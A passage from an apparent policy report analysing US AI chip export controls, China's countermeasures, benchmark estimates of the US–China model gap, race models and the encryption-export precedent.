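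| Middle | About 120 countries, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Switzerland and Poland | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then denial |
| Restricted | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each middle country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100 chips, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 50,000.

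BIS counted computing power, not chips, so the same quota would cover only about 5,600 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double the quota. Small buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these imports did not count towards the quota.

Companies could get more chips by becoming "validated end users", which BIS vetted in advance. A company from a middle country could apply for one country at a time. Its limit in that country rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count towards the national quota, but its government first had to reach an arrangement with Washington. A company from the favoured group could get a single approval for most of the world. It could place at most 25 per cent of its computing power outside the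 favoured group, with at most 7 per cent in any one country outside the group, and an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's basic quota.

The security conditions were demanding. Validated data centres had to meet the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services. Their server rooms could not have windows and needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The owner had to report its chips twice a year, have no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services of restricted countries, and remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain. The owner also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so.

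Critics objected to the ranking on several grounds. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so the rule divided the single market for chips, and two European commissioners objected on the day it came out. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, were also outside the group. The flat quota was hard to defend too, since India has about a thousand times as many people as Estonia but got the same amount. NVIDIA argued that buyers would turn to foreign suppliers.

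When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the tiers would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-class status. BIS promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but Kessler later said he did not want one.

Countries were still treated unequally without the published tiers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. At the B300's rating, each allowance came to about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the quota for the whole country under the Diffusion Rule. The Gulf states won these allowances through negotiation, investment promises and, in G42's case, a break with Chinese suppliers. A year later Brazil and Singapore were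 on the list of countries with a higher risk of diversion, whereas under the Diffusion Rule they would at least have known how many chips to expect.

### When a lower rank is justifiable

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He was writing about individuals, but a similar test for an export rule is whether a Malaysian minister could explain it to Malaysians as something other than a loss they are too weak to refuse.

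A restricted country would need to know why it is on the list before it could respond. If Washington published the evidence it relies on, such as unexplained re-exports or refused inspections, Malaysia could dispute that evidence or fix the problems. The Diffusion Rule published exact quotas and security standards, but it listed the favoured countries without setting out criteria for inclusion. Officials are reasonably wary of publishing more, because smugglers can learn from detailed criteria what to avoid and some evidence comes from spies. They could still publish the kinds of evidence they use and show the sensitive evidence to the government concerned.

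Malaysia would also need a way to improve its position. Under the Diffusion Rule, assurances could at most double a country's quota, and the rule had no procedure for joining the favoured group. Singapore offers inspections and already investigates suspected diversion, so it is the obvious test of whether good conduct now improves a country's position. Singapore's minister and Kessler agreed in November 2026 to work on practical arrangements for trusted access. If Singapore stays on the list however well it cooperates, other governments will see little point in copying it.

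Finally, the country should get something for the burden it bears. The Diffusion Rule offered a predictable supply of chips in return for security. The November 2026 rule offers Malaysia protection from the dangers of Chinese military AI, if the controls reduce those dangers, but countries that are not on the list get the same protection.

China is the hardest case. No inspection scheme would satisfy an American who objects to Chinese growth in AI as such. Someone worried only about military use could offer China conditions for easing the controls, even while doubting that Beijing would meet them. Whether a government has anything to offer China therefore depends on which of these concerns is behind its controls.

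### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known unequal rule that most of the countries it disadvantages have accepted. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1967. All other members agree not to have them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

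The treaty shows that an unequal arrangement can last if the countries with fewer rights get something in return. It also weakens the broadest form of China's complaint, because China is one of the five countries with privileged status.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export restrictions, and India spent decades largely shut out of civil nuclear trade. The group exempted India in 2008, after it agreed to separate its civil reactors from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. A restricted country did therefore gain access, but only after strong American lobbying, and the group set no general rule under which Pakistan could also have qualified.

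The NPT fails as a model for AI controls, first because governments consented to it by signing and ratifying it, whereas Malaysia learned of its new status from an American announcement. The nuclear powers also promised to limit themselves, even if they have kept that promise badly, while the United States has accepted no limit on its own AI in return for the chip controls. Salib's proposal, which would use the threat of trade restrictions to get limits on both sides, is closer to the NPT than any current rule.

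Civil and military uses are also harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear fuel. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent of the fissile form of uranium, while a weapon needs around 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. An H100 chip can train a model for drug discovery or for cyberattacks, and inspecting the chip does not reveal which. A supplier therefore cannot provide the civil technology without the military one, unless it rents out access and monitors how customers use it.

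Accepting the lower rank also means giving up more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Most countries have no use for a nuclear weapon and are safer if their neighbours have none either, but almost all want AI for hospitals, factories and schools. Giving up the bomb does not stop a country from becoming rich, but going without computing power might, if the forecasts behind the denial argument are right. Washington would therefore have to offer more in exchange for restraint as AI becomes more important.

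### China's countermeasures

China responded to American controls with controls of its own. In April 2025, during the dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, motors and weapons. On 9 October 2025 it announced a much broader system that borrowed from the American one. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the value. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent. China also planned to review case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

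The announcement came ten days after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, the 50 per cent ownership test for the Entity List. The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so if two of them owned 30 and 20 per cent of Kenari, the invented data centre in Johor, the restrictions would cover it. A listed company that controlled Kenari's board but owned only 40 per cent would not trigger them automatically, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters would have to research a company's owners, because the official list would no longer name every company under restriction.

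At a meeting in Busan on 30 October 2025, Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Under BIS's notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 to match a two-month extension of the truce, but left the text of the rule unchanged, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

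BIS had introduced the rule to stop restricted companies from buying through subsidiaries, and the meeting in Busan did not change that risk. Washington showed that it would trade a security control for minerals when it suspended the rule. This supports critics who say that the controls are partly bargaining chips. It also showed other countries that leverage can bring relief from controls, but that is little help to a country like Singapore, which controls no comparable supply.

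The truce did not restore normal trade. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reported that rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their earlier level. After the rule on rented computing power came out that month, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. It could easily retaliate by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled in late November. Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would destroy the truce.

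### Beijing's talks on limiting its own models

China may also restrict its own AI exports. In July 2026 Reuters reported that commerce ministry officials had spent a month discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Officials also considered making the theft of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*.

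The officials' reasons resembled American ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that they feared Anthropic's Mythos could find weaknesses in software that China depends on, and that they wanted to keep control of China's best technology. Earlier in the year, China had ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in May it had tightened its review of overseas deals.

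The sources described consultations, and no decision to limit the models had become public by early December. People would keep the open weights they have already downloaded, so a limit would mainly affect future releases. China would also lose the argument that it shares AI while the United States hoards it. A company in Brazil or Indonesia would then face restrictions from both countries and probably higher prices.

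### Alignment and hedging among allies

The United States wants its partners to apply similar rules, because an American ban on chipmaking machines achieves little if Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell them. After months of American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict some sales, and they bore most of the cost. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024.

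BIS reinforced the pressure in December 2024, when it extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and exempted Japan, the Netherlands and a group of other countries, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A government could therefore spare its companies the American controls by having adequate controls of its own. This resembles a published route to fewer restrictions, which the Diffusion Rule lacked, although the only reward is freedom from a foreign law.

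The Nexperia case shows how a dispute between the United States and China can hurt an ally. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia too. American officials had told the Dutch government months earlier that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister took powers over the company's decisions, citing poor management and the risk of losing its technology, and denied that the Americans had forced him to act. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after the truce.

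The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 in an attempt to offer partners more than restrictions. It is a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains from minerals to chips and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to join, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. Members take part in discussions about investment and supply but are not guaranteed access to chips. In November 2026, eleven months after Singapore signed, BIS added it to the five countries that need licences.

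The EU has mainly tried to reduce its dependence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Building one with H100s in Poland would have required twice the country's basic quota under the Diffusion Rule. The Commission also plans to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

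European ownership would protect users against an American cloud company that closes their accounts, but not against BIS, because the data centres will probably run on NVIDIA's chips, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government control those chips wherever TSMC makes them. The EU's strongest source of leverage is ASML, whose machines are needed to make the newest chips. But the Dutch government has so far used its control over ASML's exports mostly to support American policy, and using it against the United States would disrupt the supply of chips that Europe's own data centres need.

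## How the case for controls depends on the size of the gap

There are at least three gaps between American and Chinese AI, and in 2026 their sizes were very different. Defenders and critics of export controls both speak of them as a single gap.

The model gap, the distance between the best American and Chinese models, is four to nine months by most 2026 estimates. The manufacturing gap is the distance between the chips each side can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C still has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022, so China is more than four years behind on that measure. The substitution gap is the distance between a controlled item and the best equivalent a restricted buyer can get elsewhere. A Shenzhen company that rents H100s in Johor has no substitution gap for that chip, even though no Chinese factory can make one.

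A ban on chip exports works only if the manufacturing gap is wide and buyers cannot get around it by smuggling chips or renting access to them. The effect of a limit on a single model, such as the order of June 2026, depends on whether the people it shuts out can download something similar. A country that sells chips a step behind the best has to keep measuring both countries' chips. Governments cannot widen the model gap directly. They can only restrict what goes into a model or who may use it, and hope that the gap widens as a result.

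### Measuring the gap between models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and generously counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

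The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The same data therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the definition.

The leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, but not all open-weight models are. Epoch AI compared countries instead and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

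*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models first had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to expert work. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The models also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

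AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This range fits the best open-weight model better than DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's did worse on the network than a seven-month-old American model. That American model was not the strongest even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, estimates task difficulty and model ability together, on a scale where 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks.

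The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But in joint tests that CAISI and AISI published a week later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI also asked the models to attack 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. These results were preliminary, and the two institutes did not use them to estimate the gap in months.

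The gap in hacking seems to have widened in the autumn. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. At the end of November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the general gap could grow to nine months as American companies made distillation harder and rented chips became scarcer. The article also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a composite index published by the company Artificial Analysis. The company had recently changed its method, so some of that difference may come from the new tests.

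### How benchmark lag can mislead

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions the developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's four-month figure, the actual gap would be closer to eight months.

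American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's figure of seven for the American lead. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, though an upward adjustment is plausible. The addition matters for a contest between national laboratories but much less for a rule on who may use a model, since the public could not have used an unreleased model anyway.

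Some tests are too easy to separate strong models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can detect software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that on a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. Anyone who looked only at CyberGym would think the gap had closed. In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent. It is hard to convert such a percentage into a time lag without also knowing how fast scores are rising and how close they are to the maximum.

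Other errors make the gap look too large. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch test coding with a minimal set-up, when models learn to work inside much richer tools such as Claude Code. Better tools would help American models too, so it is hard to say how much this distorts the comparison. Interconnects also argues that CAISI's choice of benchmarks can exaggerate the gap.

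Price matters as well, because an attacker can pay for repeated attempts. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 completed that network in one of ten attempts. If its attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, although a real company's defenders might notice the failed attempts.

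The hardest problem is that all these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government that restricts a model needs to know how long Chinese models will take to become as good as American models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) separates these two questions, which have the same answer only if Chinese developers keep pace. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 and matched an American model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had just reached 60. The 3.4-month figure does not measure how long a Chinese developer would need to get from 51 to 60.

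### What four months buy

If an open-weight equivalent of every American model appears four months after the original, blocking foreign access to the original delays anyone who can run the equivalent by at most four months. The controls on Anthropic's two models lasted 18 days, about 15 per cent of that time.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix software before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Defenders need access to the models to do this, but the June order blocked them as well as attackers, so they couldn't use the first two weeks to prepare. ENISA got Mythos 5 only about three months after its release, which left about a quarter of the preparation time if the lag is four months.

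The assumption proved too pessimistic for Mythos 5. Four months after Mythos 5 was released, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had a level of hacking ability that closed models had reached before that release, according to Epoch's figures. If the lag were seven months, the 18 days would be about 8 per cent of the time available.

A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles every four months. A model that trails by L months can then complete tasks 2^(−L/4) times as long as the leader's. If the leader can complete 16-hour tasks, a model four months behind can complete 8-hour tasks (half as long), a model seven months behind can complete tasks of a little under 5 hours (about 30 per cent), and a model nine months behind can complete tasks of about 3 hours 20 minutes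 (about 21 per cent).

If the lag stays at four months, the difference in hours keeps growing. A year later, the leader would handle 128-hour tasks and the follower 64-hour tasks. The same lag in months therefore gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is fast.

But a model may not need to match the leader to do harm. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind, had turned security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. No restriction on American models protects Firefox's users from GLM-5.3. In the Chrome test, by contrast, the best American models in July could do something dangerous that Kimi K3 could not. Restricting a model prevents harm while it can do a dangerous task that freely available models cannot. A lag measured in months does not show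 whether any such task exists.

### What race models say about a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the claim that a lead makes the world safer. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

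Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it. Or it can get in front by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. It holds back as long as s is no greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. At the same level of enmity, the chance falls to 50 per cent with a lead of 0.4 and to zero with a lead of 0.8.

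In this model, a larger lead always reduces the danger, but more enmity increases it, and export controls may increase both. Suppose a control widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the rival's resentment raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the control makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which is a difficulty for a policy that relies on measuring the gap.

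The result depends on strong assumptions: the leader spends its whole lead on safety, the first team to finish takes everything, and a runner-up that cannot win stops cutting corners. The last is doubtful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which studies races between rival states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe focus more on the state that is behind, which may gamble on a risky system because it has little to gain from being careful.

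A simple invented example shows how this can reverse the conclusion. The follower can be careful or reckless, with the chances below. In all other cases, the leader wins safely.

| The leader's advantage | If the follower is careful | If the follower is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% safe win | 15% safe win, 15% disaster |
| Large | 2% safe win | 5% safe win, 5% disaster |

A follower with enmity of 0.7 values the leader's victory at 0.3. If the lead is small, being careful is worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.37 to the follower and being reckless is worth 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.36, so it stays careful. If the lead is large, being careful is worth 0.314 and being reckless is worth 0.32, so it becomes reckless, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5 per cent. With enmity of 0.8, the follower is reckless in both cases, and the larger lead cuts the chance of disaster from 15 to 5 per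 cent. Whether a larger lead adds to the danger therefore depends on the follower's enmity.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model closer to chip controls, in which competitors buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. But subsidising a competitor that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often increases the risk, because the rivals respond by sacrificing more safety. Export controls shift the advantage in a similar, though not identical, way by raising the other side's costs. The safety argument for controls would then require American developers to be much more careful than Chinese ones, and there is little evidence that they are.

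None of these models includes a figure for how many months of lead are enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that American policy suggests the larger the lead, the better. David Sacks said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, extra months make no further difference once the lead is as large as the enmity.

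### Wide gaps, narrow gaps and urgency

One argument against controls is that they work only when they aren't needed. If the gap is wide, the rival has no good substitute for what is restricted, so a control is easy to maintain, but the rival is also too far behind to be an urgent threat. Once the gap is narrow enough for the threat to be urgent, substitutes are widely available and the control is easy to get around.

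This is mostly right for access to models. When Chinese models were a year behind, a ban on Chinese users would have kept them from a much better product, though American models of the time could do little damage. With a gap of four months, a ban protects only briefly, and each new open-weight release reduces the number of abilities it withholds. The exception is when frontier models improve suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever increases in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After such a jump, the gap is both wide and urgently dangerous, so restricting the new model is worth more than it would be at the average lag.

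For chips, both halves of this argument fail. A wide manufacturing gap makes a ban harder to enforce in one respect, because buyers will pay so much to get round it. The premium on H200 servers in China can cover the cost of many forged documents. If Huawei sold an equally good chip in large numbers, few buyers would bother to smuggle NVIDIA's, but the ban would still be undermined because they could use Huawei's instead.

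Chip controls are no less urgent when the manufacturing gap is wide, because chips work for years and a government cannot recall them once it learns that the buyer's models are catching up. Anyone who wants to limit China's computing power has to do so while China still depends on foreign chips. Anthropic reasons this way when it describes the task as largely one of not squandering an existing advantage. On this argument, a ban would come too late to be useful once Chinese factories can supply what NVIDIA supplies.

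In 2026 China was close behind the United States in models but far behind in chip manufacturing, which favours controls on chips over controls on access to models. But the United States had roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, as 80,000 Hours notes, and its models were still only about six and a half months ahead. Either computing power matters less than supporters of denying it to China believe, or Chinese developers had other help.

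### What happens once equivalents spread

American export law has a test for the substitution gap. Under the EAR's foreign availability procedure, a control should be removed if a comparable item is in fact available to the restricted country from a source outside the United States, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The president can still keep the control by deciding that removing it would harm national security.

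The United States has lifted controls under this test before. In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted controls on exports of mid-range personal computers to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections, because factories in Asia were making copies. In 2015 BIS found that a Chinese company was making plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into chips, that were comparable to the controlled American ones. It later dropped the control. From October 2022, however, it required licences for American equipment going to China's most advanced chip factories. A finding of foreign availability therefore holds only while the government's aims stay the same.

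To apply the test to AI chips, suppose BIS refuses a thousand H100s to Kenari, the invented data centre in Johor, and Kenari turns to Huawei. The Ascend 910C has about 81 per cent of the H100's processing performance, which a lawyer could call comparable, but only 9 per cent of the Rubin's. The obstacle is quantity, because Huawei makes a small fraction of what NVIDIA makes and Chinese customers want all of it. The formal procedure may not apply anyway, since it covers items controlled for "national security" and BIS bases the AI chip rules mainly on "regional stability", a separate legal ground.

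By contrast, anyone can copy open-weight models, so their supply is unlimited and only their quality is in doubt. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models reflected this. The statute that Lutnick cited in June 2026 directs the Commerce Department to consider how far a technology has developed abroad and whether a control would limit its spread, but his letter mentioned neither.

The most complete precedent is encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily get permission to export encryption only if its keys were limited to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible values. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in the version most foreigners got. In 1995 a French researcher took eight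 days to break a message protected with a 40-bit key, using spare time on about 120 computers.

By then equivalents existed abroad. Phil Zimmermann gave away his encryption program PGP in the United States in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. An Australian programmer wrote a free version of the software that secures web connections. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign products that were just as secure.

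President Clinton anticipated the foreign-availability argument when he moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996. He declared in the order that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and he exempted encryption from the foreign-availability test. The controls lasted another three years. In January 2000, the government allowed the export of ordinary encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single review, but kept the ban for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

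Most people use whatever comes with their software, so the encryption controls left millions of foreigners weakly protected and easier to spy on for several years. But criminals and governments that cared about secrecy could download something better. A restriction on an AI model would probably be just as uneven once an open-weight equivalent exists. It would inconvenience a hospital in Lyon that buys a standard product, but hardly affect a foreign intelligence service with its own servers and engineers.

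One good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but building a leading AI model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. Equivalent models should therefore appear more slowly and in smaller numbers, which is the best reason to expect AI controls to last longer than encryption controls did. Still, knowing that a capability is possible helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

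The encryption rules also did lasting damage. Programmers had built the weak export version into web software around the world, and much of that software still supported it after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the weak version.

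## Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

In 2026 Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, even though American developers had many times as much computing power. Supporters of the chip controls think the lag would have been shorter, or gone altogether, if China had been able to buy NVIDIA's chips freely. Critics think a lag of only seven months after four years shows that the controls failed. Both views depend on how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, which nobody has observed.

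There is good evidence that the controls left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. The shortage probably also held back Chinese models, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

### The China that nobody has observed

The controls have changed repeatedly. NVIDIA sold the A800 and H800, its first chips for China, from late 2022 until the United States banned them in October 2023. It then sold the H20 from February 2024 until April 2025, according to Epoch AI. A large model can take a year or more to plan, train and release, so a developer could start work under one version of the rules and release the model under another.

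DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the famous $5.6 million figure, was trained on 2,048 H800s using almost 2.8 million chip-hours, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. That is about 57 days of running time. The H800 was legal when NVIDIA sold it and had about the same processing speed as the H100. The model's success shows that the 2022 rule was loose, but it is poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

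Chinese firms also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted it. Huawei had also obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. It turned much of these supplies into AI chips in 2025, after the memory control took effect, so comparing its output with the dates of the rules would make the control appear to have had no effect.

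Other events complicate the comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips, so Chinese investment would have risen even without the controls. From 2025 the Chinese government discouraged or blocked purchases from NVIDIA, so it caused part of the shortage itself.

If the export controls work, China's share of new computing power should be lower than its demand would suggest. Its companies should pay more than foreign companies do for the same parts and have money they cannot spend on chips. After a delay, their models should fall further behind. If the controls don't work, Chinese chips should make up for the missing imports at a similar cost, and Chinese models should keep pace. Those who think the controls have backfired also expect China's chipmakers to improve faster than they would have if they had to compete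 with NVIDIA.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures. China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, as one would expect from rules that limit how powerful each chip can be.

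Chinese estimates are higher. The engineer Wu Hequan puts China at 21 per cent of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 46 per cent, and he expects China to reach 30 per cent by 2030, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). He seems to be counting all kinds of computing, including ordinary servers that the controls do not cover. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that outside estimates for China are lower bounds, because information about its data centres is limited.

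An official figure helps with the scale. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, at which an H100 performs 990 trillion a second, the total is

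2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 million H100s.

China's computing power is growing very fast but is still small compared with what the United States adds in a year. Epoch estimates that NVIDIA will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power.

How much would China have without the controls? During the months when NVIDIA could sell the H800 there, China accounted for 19 per cent of its data-centre sales, and in 2024 for about 13 per cent of its revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept a share between those two figures, they would have received the equivalent of

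- 23 million × 0.13 ≈ 3.0 million H100s in 2026, or
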